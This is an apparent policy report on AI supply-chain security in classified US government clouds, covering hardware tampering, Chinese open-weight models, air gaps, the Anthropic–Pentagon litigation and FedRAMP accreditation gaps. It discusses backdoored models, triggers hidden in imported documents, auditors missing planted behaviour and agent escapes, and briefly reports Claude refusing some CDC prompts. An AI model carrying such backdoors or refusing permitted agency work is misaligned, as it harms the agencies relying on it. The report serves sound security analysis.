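Hardware is harder to tamper with than software, because an attacker usually needs access to the design, the factory or the shipment. Tampered hardware is also harder to repair, because a software update can't remove an added component.

AI data centres depend on Chinese manufacturing. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan, but the Chinese company Innolight is among the largest makers of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between servers. Data centres also need batteries for backup power, and the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. Governments do not publish parts lists for classified cloud regions, so outsiders cannot tell how much those regions depend on Chinese parts.

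This dependence means that China could cut off supplies, and it may give Chinese intelligence services a chance to tamper with the products. It doesn't show that they have done so, and there is much less public evidence of tampering than of dependence. In 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Such a device is a good reason to remove a product, but it could be there for maintenance, and Reuters did not report that anyone had used one for sabotage.

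The most famous allegation about servers is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that some of the boards had reached Amazon and Apple. All three companies denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

But tampering of this kind is possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the NSA intercepting shipments of network equipment and adding surveillance tools before delivery. The public learned of this only through the leak, so the lack of a confirmed Chinese case is weak evidence that none exists. Known dependence is enough to justify finding second suppliers and inspecting parts, but an accusation of sabotage requires a device that other experts can examine.

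Nobody has a complete picture of the suppliers. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that AI lacks the asset mapping and protection standards that other essential industries have, and calls on the President to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Designation would help the government learn what it depends on, but would not by itself replace any components.

### Chinese open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best come from China. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of these Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies kept buying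 it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The investigation covered three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they told the committees:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts |
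| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Replacing one of them could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI |

Anysphere's case matters most for government supply chains. The public learned where Composer 2 came from only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A government contractor could therefore use an American coding tool without knowing that a Chinese model was writing part of its software, and that software could later go into a classified region. The chairmen note that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it harder to trace than a radio on a phone mast.

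The evidence that the models themselves are dangerous to their users is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is a defect for anyone relying on the code, but the behaviour alone does not show whether it is deliberate or a side effect of training a model to avoid those subjects.

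The chairmen's case also raises two different problems, copying and hacking. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), by NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese developers of using billions of tokens of output from American models to train their own. If true, this harms the American developers, but it does not show that the resulting models contain backdoors. On hacking, the chairmen warn that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks and that its safeguards can be removed cheaply. Keeping the model out of federal offices would not stop hackers from downloading it.

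The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- building an American open-weight alternative
- setting a standard for recording where models come from
- creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI components in a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
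- testing Chinese models systematically

According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. The ban depends heavily on the record-keeping, because an agency cannot exclude a model it does not know it has.

Companies have good reasons to use these models. They are cheap and perform well, and companies can adapt them to their own data. The chairmen accept that running one on US servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded copy also keeps working if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models in general, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

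Some of these advantages are greatest on an isolated network, where a model has to run locally. IANS reports that one Chinese military project required an offline network with models from four Chinese developers. An agency that holds the weights can also search them for backdoors, though the auditing experiments described earlier often missed hidden behaviour. The ability to inspect open weights is therefore an advantage, but it is not enough to make a model from an untrusted developer safe for secret work.

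Based on the chairmen's account, a ban alone might not last. Bot Mutiny reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. As long as that gap remains, contractors will have a financial reason to look for exceptions.

### What an air gap stops and what it delays

The malicious code in Orion and LiteLLM was built to contact servers on the internet. It could not have reached them from inside a classified region, so the thieves would have received nothing unless someone inside carried the data out. An air gap is therefore a strong defence against this kind of theft.

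Disconnecting a system from the internet is a weaker defence against sabotage than against data theft, because sabotage may need no outside contact. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, but the program already contained its instructions.

| Route | What an air gap stops | What remains |
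|---|---|---|
| Malicious software update | Sending secrets out and receiving new instructions | Deleting or altering data inside the region |
| Tampered hardware | Remote control over the internet | Built-in faults, and hidden radios if the building does not block their signals |
| Open-weight model with a backdoor | Reports to the developer, and triggers that an outsider types | Triggers in imported documents or in ordinary questions |
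| Loss of a foreign supplier | Nothing | Shortages of parts and replacements |

An air gap also delays updates, which can help. If a region waited 14 days before installing any new release, both LiteLLM attacks would have failed, because the maintainers withdrew the malicious versions within hours. The delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds updates, which went undiscovered for months. Testing during the wait might not have helped either, because the malicious code could stay inactive for about 14 days.

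The drawback is that genuine repairs also arrive late. If a cloud company fixes a serious flaw in its hypervisor on the first of the month, the classified copy in this example stays vulnerable until at least the 15th. Publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. LiteLLM's maintainers warn that AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack before users have time to upgrade, and they plan to give customers the most important fixes privately first. A cloud company could likewise deliver a fix to its classified regions before announcing it.

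Only someone or something already inside the region could exploit the flaw during the delay, so slow repairs increase the risks that an air gap does least to prevent.

An agency could let urgent security fixes through quickly and hold back all other updates. That would shorten the delay where it matters most, but it would also give attackers a reason to label malicious updates as urgent fixes, which would get less scrutiny. Specifying exact versions, as LiteLLM's container image did in March, at least ensures that nothing changes until someone decides to change it.

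Cleaning up after a compromise is also slower in a classified region. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on their machines. Cleared staff would have to do that work in a classified region, using warnings and clean software that someone had carried in from outside. New versions of a model arrive by the same route, so the agency also has to decide how far to trust the developer that supplies them.

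## The court record on whether a developer can alter a deployed model

A classified region relies on an AI developer for each new version of a model, but the developer cannot necessarily change a version already running there. In 2026 this became a central issue in two court cases between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's executives described under oath what the company could and could not do to Claude on military networks, and the government's lawyers had good reason to contest anything they thought was false.

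### How the dispute reached two courts

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Days later, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

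Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under Section 3252, a 2010 military procurement law. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that law can take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

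### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

Judge Lin wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. The model also doesn't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, because it cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program.

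The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much more limited safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the scores could help an agency notice misuse only if someone on the government's side reads them.

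Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its usage policy and no direct view of how the military uses Claude. If an officer used the model for a prohibited purpose, the company would have to find out from someone else and then rely on its contract.

A developer's choices can still affect an agency's work even if the developer has no access to the agency's systems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

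Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behaviour. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with an expected standard and with human responses. Anthropic responds to requests and feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation. The Pentagon decides when to deploy the model.

### How much weight the sworn evidence deserves

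Most of these facts come from written declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company's reputation was at stake in the case. Judge Lin decided it without a trial, so neither of them faced cross-examination before a jury. Her order describes no independent inspection of the classified systems.

But the Pentagon and its contractors ran those systems and could have contradicted the declarations with records or testimony from their own engineers. The government did not dispute Anthropic's account of its access, and the government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. The evidence is therefore much stronger than a company's unsworn description of its own product.

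The evidence also reduces the concern that a developer's engineers might read analysts' questions while maintaining a model. Anthropic could not see the questions analysts asked Claude Gov.

Neither side in the case had much reason to examine what the cloud operator's staff could do. After Anthropic delivers the model, someone has to load the weights and maintain the servers. The court record is good evidence that Anthropic could not change the running copy, but it does not rule out that someone else could.

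### The Pentagon's memo and its changing explanation

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead. He later said that reorganisations had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers.

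Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also raised the possibility of backdoors, hidden biases and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The memo did not explain how Anthropic could reach a deployed model to do any of this.

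In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it.

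The government also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully understand. Judge Lin concluded that trust was the only factor in the government's case that was unique to Anthropic.

Two of the events behind that loss of trust look less serious in the court record than in the memo. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He later said he based this claim on a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its restrictions. Having to call during an emergency could cause a damaging delay, but it would not give Anthropic technical control of the model.

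The memo also included a complaint that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. An Anthropic executive had raised the question with a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the executive's comment to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

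### The argument from future updates

Once the government stopped relying on live access, its case depended on four claims:

- Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude.
- The military needs new versions.
- Nobody can fully inspect an AI model.
- The military therefore has to trust the developer, and it no longer trusts Anthropic.

Anthropic does not deny that its training shapes Claude, but says that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that the Pentagon tests and approves each version. The D.C. Circuit found this insufficient because Anthropic can still influence the military through the models it delivers. That is technically correct, but the influence has to get past the Pentagon's tests and cannot begin until the Pentagon installs the new model.

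The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon needs updated models and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic replied that the Pentagon controls the timing of updates, which the government did not contest. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Judge Lin held that a possible flaw in a future model was not urgent enough to justify acting before the company could respond. An agency could keep using a tested version while it investigated a supplier, but models improve so quickly that keeping the same one for years would put the agency at a disadvantage.

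Two of the appeals judges also raised the difficulty of inspecting models at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic pointed to the Pentagon's extensive tests, which include the tasks the military intends to give the model. The government offered Judge Lin no evidence that those tests would miss a planted flaw, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found tampering.

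The government could have made a stronger case on this point. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, auditors often failed to find hidden behaviour. Judge Lin's finding reflects the evidence the government gave her and does not establish that the Pentagon's tests can detect sabotage. But tests can miss hidden behaviour in any developer's models, so this is a reason to improve testing for all of them rather than to single out Anthropic.

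The last claim, about trust, was the most contested. The government cited Anthropic's public statements, its refusal to accept the government's terms, and the comment about the military operation. Anthropic objected in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress had designed the 2018 law to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. It said it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

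Judge Lin also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The usage restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was reportedly already deploying.

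An open refusal is weak evidence that a company will secretly sabotage its product. A developer planning sabotage would have good reason to accept the customer's terms and avoid attention. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, so signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic might openly train a future model to decline certain military tasks. That would be a problem for a commander who needed those tasks done, though an open refusal should be much easier to detect with ordinary tests than a backdoor. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose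 another supplier, which Judge Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

### Why the courts reached different results

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as the table shows. The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

| Issue | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain law |
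| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other acts |
| Whether motive matters | Yes. The law concerns covert, hostile acts | No. A bad motive is unnecessary |
| Future versions of Claude | A hypothetical danger, and the Pentagon controls deployment | A real source of risk, because Anthropic shapes each version |
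| Reason for the designation | Mainly retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Suppose a developer announced that its next model would refuse to select targets without human approval. Under Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, this would not be a supply-chain risk, because the developer would be acting openly and without hostility. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, it could be one, because the developer would be shaping the product in a way that denied the military a function it wanted. Good intentions would not matter, since the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

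The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The rulings are therefore compatible on the main technical point. A developer without access to a deployed model can still influence the version that replaces it.

The D.C. Circuit also gave the Pentagon more freedom to choose its response. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Judge Lin found only standard statements that milder measures were unavailable, with no sign that officials had considered any. An agency that doubts a developer might, for example, keep an approved version longer or test the next one more thoroughly.

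The appeals court had declined in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That is a reason for judges to defer to officials, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would tamper with Claude.

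Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. She thought Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

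Her reading better fits the ordinary idea of a saboteur as someone who hides what they are doing. The majority's reading better covers the practical danger that a model will stop performing a task, whatever the developer's reason. But it also covers much of normal AI development, because developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. Under that reading, the law would leave the Secretary to decide which of those developers to exclude.

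On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

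The San Francisco case may also continue. The government appealed Judge Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so Judge Lin's ruling has not restored Anthropic's place in the Pentagon's supply chain.

### OpenAI's different arrangement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order against Anthropic. In a statement on 28 February, it said its models would run only in the cloud and that it would operate their safeguards itself. The safeguards include safety filters called classifiers, which OpenAI said it could update. It also said that its engineers with security clearances would help the government, and that cleared safety researchers would be involved.

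The agreement allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also contains protections against mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's announced arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards after deployment | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update its classifiers |
| Developer's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's requests and feedback | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
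| Main evidence | Sworn declarations that the government did not rebut | The company's public statement |

Under its arrangement, OpenAI appears to keep more influence after deployment than Anthropic had. If one of OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, a faulty or malicious update could interrupt a military task even if the model's weights stayed the same. That is closer to the danger in Michael's original memo than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov. OpenAI's cleared employees could also pose an insider risk.

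In return, OpenAI may be better able to notice misuse or a malfunctioning model. Anthropic depends on others to tell it about such problems in Claude Gov, and its usage limits are hard to enforce if nobody does. A developer that monitors its own model can respond sooner, but the government has to give it more access.

Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal message quoted in a news report that the government filed in court. He was criticising a rival on the day the Pentagon cut ties with his own company, so his judgement is not independent evidence. OpenAI's description of the layer has not faced a comparable challenge in court.

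The security of OpenAI's arrangement depends heavily on who approves changes to the safeguards. If the Pentagon tests each classifier update before installing it, OpenAI's updates would face much the same check as Anthropic's new models. If OpenAI can install updates on its own, a single insider at the company might be able to change how the system behaves after the Pentagon has approved it.

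## What government cloud accreditation checks and what it leaves out

Accreditation should settle questions such as whether a developer may update a model's safeguards on its own. Accreditation, which US rules call authorisation, is a government's formal decision that a system may handle data of a given sensitivity. Its requirements cover servers, networks and staff in detail but rarely mention AI models. A cloud service can therefore meet all of them even if nobody has checked how its model behaves.

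### The steps to an authorisation

A US authorisation starts by defining a boundary around everything it covers. For a cloud service, this usually includes the servers, the management plane and the accounts of the people who maintain them. Anything outside the boundary gets much less scrutiny. If a developer trains a model in its own data centre and delivers it to a government cloud, the boundary covers the finished model but usually not the data centre.

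The cloud company then works through a list of controls, which are security requirements such as keeping logs or limiting who can change a program. Most come from SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue. Riskier systems need more controls. In 2023 the lists for civilian agencies contained 156 controls for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. The government has since revised the lists.

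The company writes a system security plan explaining how it meets each control. An outside assessor checks the plan by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing parts of the system. An authorising official at the agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. During the continuous monitoring that follows, the company scans for flaws, reports major changes and undergoes regular reassessment.

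The official's signature means the agency has accepted the risks it knows about. It does not rule out risks that the company omitted from the plan and the assessor missed.

### Three schemes built on one catalogue

The US government runs three main schemes, for different kinds of data.

| Scheme | Data | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) | Unclassified federal data | FedRAMP certifies the service, and each agency authorises its own use of it |
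| Defense Department impact levels | Pentagon data, from public to secret | DISA gives the service a provisional authorisation, and each Pentagon customer authorises its own system |
| Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 | Intelligence systems, including top secret ones | An authorising official at the intelligence agency |

Much of the Pentagon's scheme builds on FedRAMP. DISA accepts a moderate FedRAMP approval for IL2 and adds its own requirements at higher levels. ICD 503 makes each intelligence agency responsible for managing risks to its systems and encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments.

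Intelligence agencies choose their security controls using CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems that also applies to the Pentagon's secret systems. They rate the possible damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and keep the three ratings separate, whereas civilian agencies apply the highest of the three to the whole system. An archive of old intelligence reports might rate high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. Under CNSSI 1253, it would need the strictest protection against spying but not against outages.

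This flexibility saves money, but it makes the integrity rating especially important for AI. If officials add a model to that archive and keep the old ratings, the system may have strong protection against theft but only moderate protection against tampering. Analysts would then rely on the model for new conclusions, so tampering would do more harm than when the system only stored reports.

FedRAMP publishes its rules in far more detail than the intelligence agencies do. All three schemes draw on SP 800-53, so FedRAMP's rules are a useful guide to what the others probably check. But FedRAMP's rules cannot show which extra controls a particular classified region applies, or how well it applies them.

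### FedRAMP's 2026 rules

FedRAMP is replacing its older approval route, Rev5, with a faster one called 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot and that applications for new Rev5 certifications would end on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 approvals should end by the close of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

FedRAMP also renamed its authorisations "certifications" and its low, moderate and high levels Classes B, C and D. It added an entry level, Class A, for which a company can submit an existing commercial security audit. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* explains that the letters avoid confusion with the Pentagon's impact levels and describe the depth of the assessment rather than the quality of the security.

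Under Rev5, companies write long descriptions of how they meet each control, while under 20x they show that they achieve the 46 outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). One outcome is that the company logs and monitors changes to its service. Five of the 46 are optional for some services. Companies largely choose and justify their own methods.

The evidence should also be more recent. FedRAMP (2026) requires an application to show the state of the service within the previous seven days. For Class B, the outside assessment must be no more than three months old, and the company should have at least one automated check for each indicator. An automated check can catch a changed setting that a yearly review would miss. But the indicators are broad, so much depends on what each company chooses to measure. In the pilot, the assessor's job was to "analyze and validate the information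 presented" by the company, according to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*.

20x does not yet cover the hyperscalers' own data centres. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* explains that the first three phases were for services that run on infrastructure with an existing Rev5 certification. Rules for companies that operate their own hardware are due in 2027. An AI company with a 20x certification therefore depends on an older, separate assessment of the servers and hypervisor beneath its service.

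FedRAMP 20x also has no full certification for the most sensitive unclassified work, where a failure could cost lives. FedRAMP planned a Class D pilot for at most ten companies, with applications in the first week of December 2026 and final submissions in March 2027. The pilot is to add indicators on foreign ownership, control and influence.

### What the controls cover

None of the 46 indicators mentions AI models or weights. Several still apply, because a model is a file that runs on servers and is maintained by people with accounts. The table compares the indicators with six of the threats from earlier sections.

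| Threat | What the rules require | What they reach in part | What they do not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to another tenant | Limits on access and network traffic | Leaks through shared hardware | Measuring what a tenant can learn from timing |
| Abuse by cloud staff | Minimum access for each person, and tamper-resistant logs | Misuse of access that someone needs for their job | Approval by two people |
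| Tampered software | Cryptographic integrity checks and a record of changes | Malicious code that a supplier has signed | Comparing a finished program with its source code |
| Altered weights | Nothing specific to weights | Changes to the stored file, if the company includes it in its integrity checks | Changes in memory after the model loads |
| Backdoor planted before approval | Nothing specific to models | Risks from suppliers in general | Testing the model's behaviour or its training data |
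| Unsafe agent | Minimum access for software accounts, and limits on outgoing traffic | Harm an agent does with access it needs | Testing what the agent does |

The indicators link to controls in SP 800-53, and some of the gaps come from FedRAMP's choice of controls. None of the indicators links to SC-31, which requires an organisation to look for covert channels and estimate their capacity. They do link to SC-4, which requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. A strict assessor could use SC-4 to ask about leaks between GPUs, but is not required to measure them.

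SP 800-53 includes two-person approval for sensitive commands and system changes, and the draft SL5 standard relies on it heavily, but the 20x indicators do not link to those controls. Ordinary access limits protect much less against an engineer whose job is to install the model weights than against an employee who has no reason to touch them.

The most useful indicator for weights is the one under which companies are to use cryptography to "validate the integrity of machine-based information resources." In October 2026 FedRAMP linked it to further controls on signed software components and on authenticating code. A weights file fits naturally under this indicator, but a company could check only its programs, so an agency that relies on the certification should ask which files the checks include.

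Suppose a cloud company verifies the developer's signature on a new model, records the file's fingerprint, lets only six engineers install it and logs everything they do. The company would have good evidence for the indicators on integrity, suppliers, access and logging. It would still pass all of those checks if the developer's training data had taught the model to leave one country's missile tests out of its summaries.

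Two broader indicators come closer to covering the model's behaviour, but neither requires anyone to look for hidden behaviour. One requires companies to identify, review and reduce supply-chain risks, and a careful company might count poisoned training data among them. The other calls for automated tests of changes during deployment. A new model is a change, but a company could meet this requirement by confirming that the service starts and answers promptly.

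Although the rules don't mention AI, FedRAMP's indicators address the kinds of weakness behind the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, one requires companies to limit outgoing traffic, and another requires them to lock privileged accounts after suspicious activity. If companies applied these requirements strictly, they could prevent many similar escapes. The requirements would help less with an agent that does damage using access it needs for its task.

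### Faster approval for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing some AI services for approval. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the program, said in its announcement that federal agencies' chief information officers had urgently requested this. GSA expected these approvals to take a few weeks instead of months, and warned that FedRAMP's other projects would slow down.

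FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for priority. A service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and access by role
- keep customers' data separate and protected
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the chief information officers' council
- be available through GSA's main purchasing programme
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

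The second criterion is the only one that deals with the model itself. Under it, model information learned from an agency's data could not leave the agency's environment without permission. This is valuable protection for secrets, but it doesn't address whether the model is reliable or has a backdoor. The other criteria concern features, demand, purchasing and speed.

These criteria only decided which services went first, and every service still had to pass a security review. Neither the criteria nor the review included a test of the model's behaviour. An agency that saw ChatGPT on the priority list might reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the model for government work, when FedRAMP had mainly established that agencies wanted it and that OpenAI could meet the requirements quickly.

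By November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company to earn a full 20x certification at Class C, formerly the moderate level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that ChatGPT held a pilot certification at the same class and Google's Gemini for Government one at Class B. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot services widely, but it lacked the data to show how widely.

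Congress has pushed the Pentagon in the same direction. Its defence authorisation act for 2026 requires deadlines for officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Deadlines can prevent needless delay, but they also leave officials less time to ask about vague parts of the plan, as DISA's experience with Microsoft shows.

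### What Microsoft left out of its security plan

On 28 February 2025, Microsoft completed a 125-page security plan for the cloud systems it ran for the Defense Department. About two-thirds of the way through, several paragraphs described "escorted access", in which staff who had passed background screening would accompany any "non-screened personnel" who needed to work on the system.

The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, or explain that some escorts were contractors from a staffing company. ProPublica, which obtained a copy, reports that DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement. It did disclose that it used escorts, but an official could easily have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean American employees still waiting for a background check.

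Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, called this "a case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". That is partly fair to Microsoft, since DISA could have asked who the unscreened people were. But Microsoft knew the engineers did not meet the Pentagon's citizenship rule, so it was in a much better position than DISA to see that the detail mattered.

Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, the firm that assessed its cloud, as FedRAMP's rules allow. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos would not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

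A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos strongly denied this and pointed out that an independent non-profit body accredits and audits it. No published evidence shows that Kratos changed a finding to please Microsoft. There is still a conflict of interest, because only the company being assessed, not the agencies that rely on the assessment, can choose a different assessor next time.

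Kratos also said its job was to determine whether a company has documented its controls accurately. Such an assessor might approve a statement that is true but incomplete. MA-5, the SP 800-53 control on maintenance staff, already required escorts to be technically competent, and many of Microsoft's were not. The failure was therefore both in what the plan disclosed and in how the control was checked.

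FedRAMP's 2026 rules require companies to apply in their own name and make them responsible for the accuracy and completeness of their applications, even when an assessor supplies some of the information. This clarifies who is to blame for an omission without making it easier to find, and companies still hire their own assessors. Asking directly which countries staff work from would have been more useful in this case.

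Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP's public listings have also shown which outside services each product uses and whether those services have their own certifications, according to FedRAMP's record of changes. This could help an agency discover that a product depends on another company's model, but not who maintains that model.

### What official auditors have found

In *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP when they authorised cloud services. One agency was using 90 services that had not been through FedRAMP.

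In *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements When Using Commercial Cloud Services* (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general found that the military services had chosen clouds with the right approvals, but their authorising officials had not reviewed all the required documents about the risks to their own systems. Reusing another body's approval is efficient only if officials read that body's findings.

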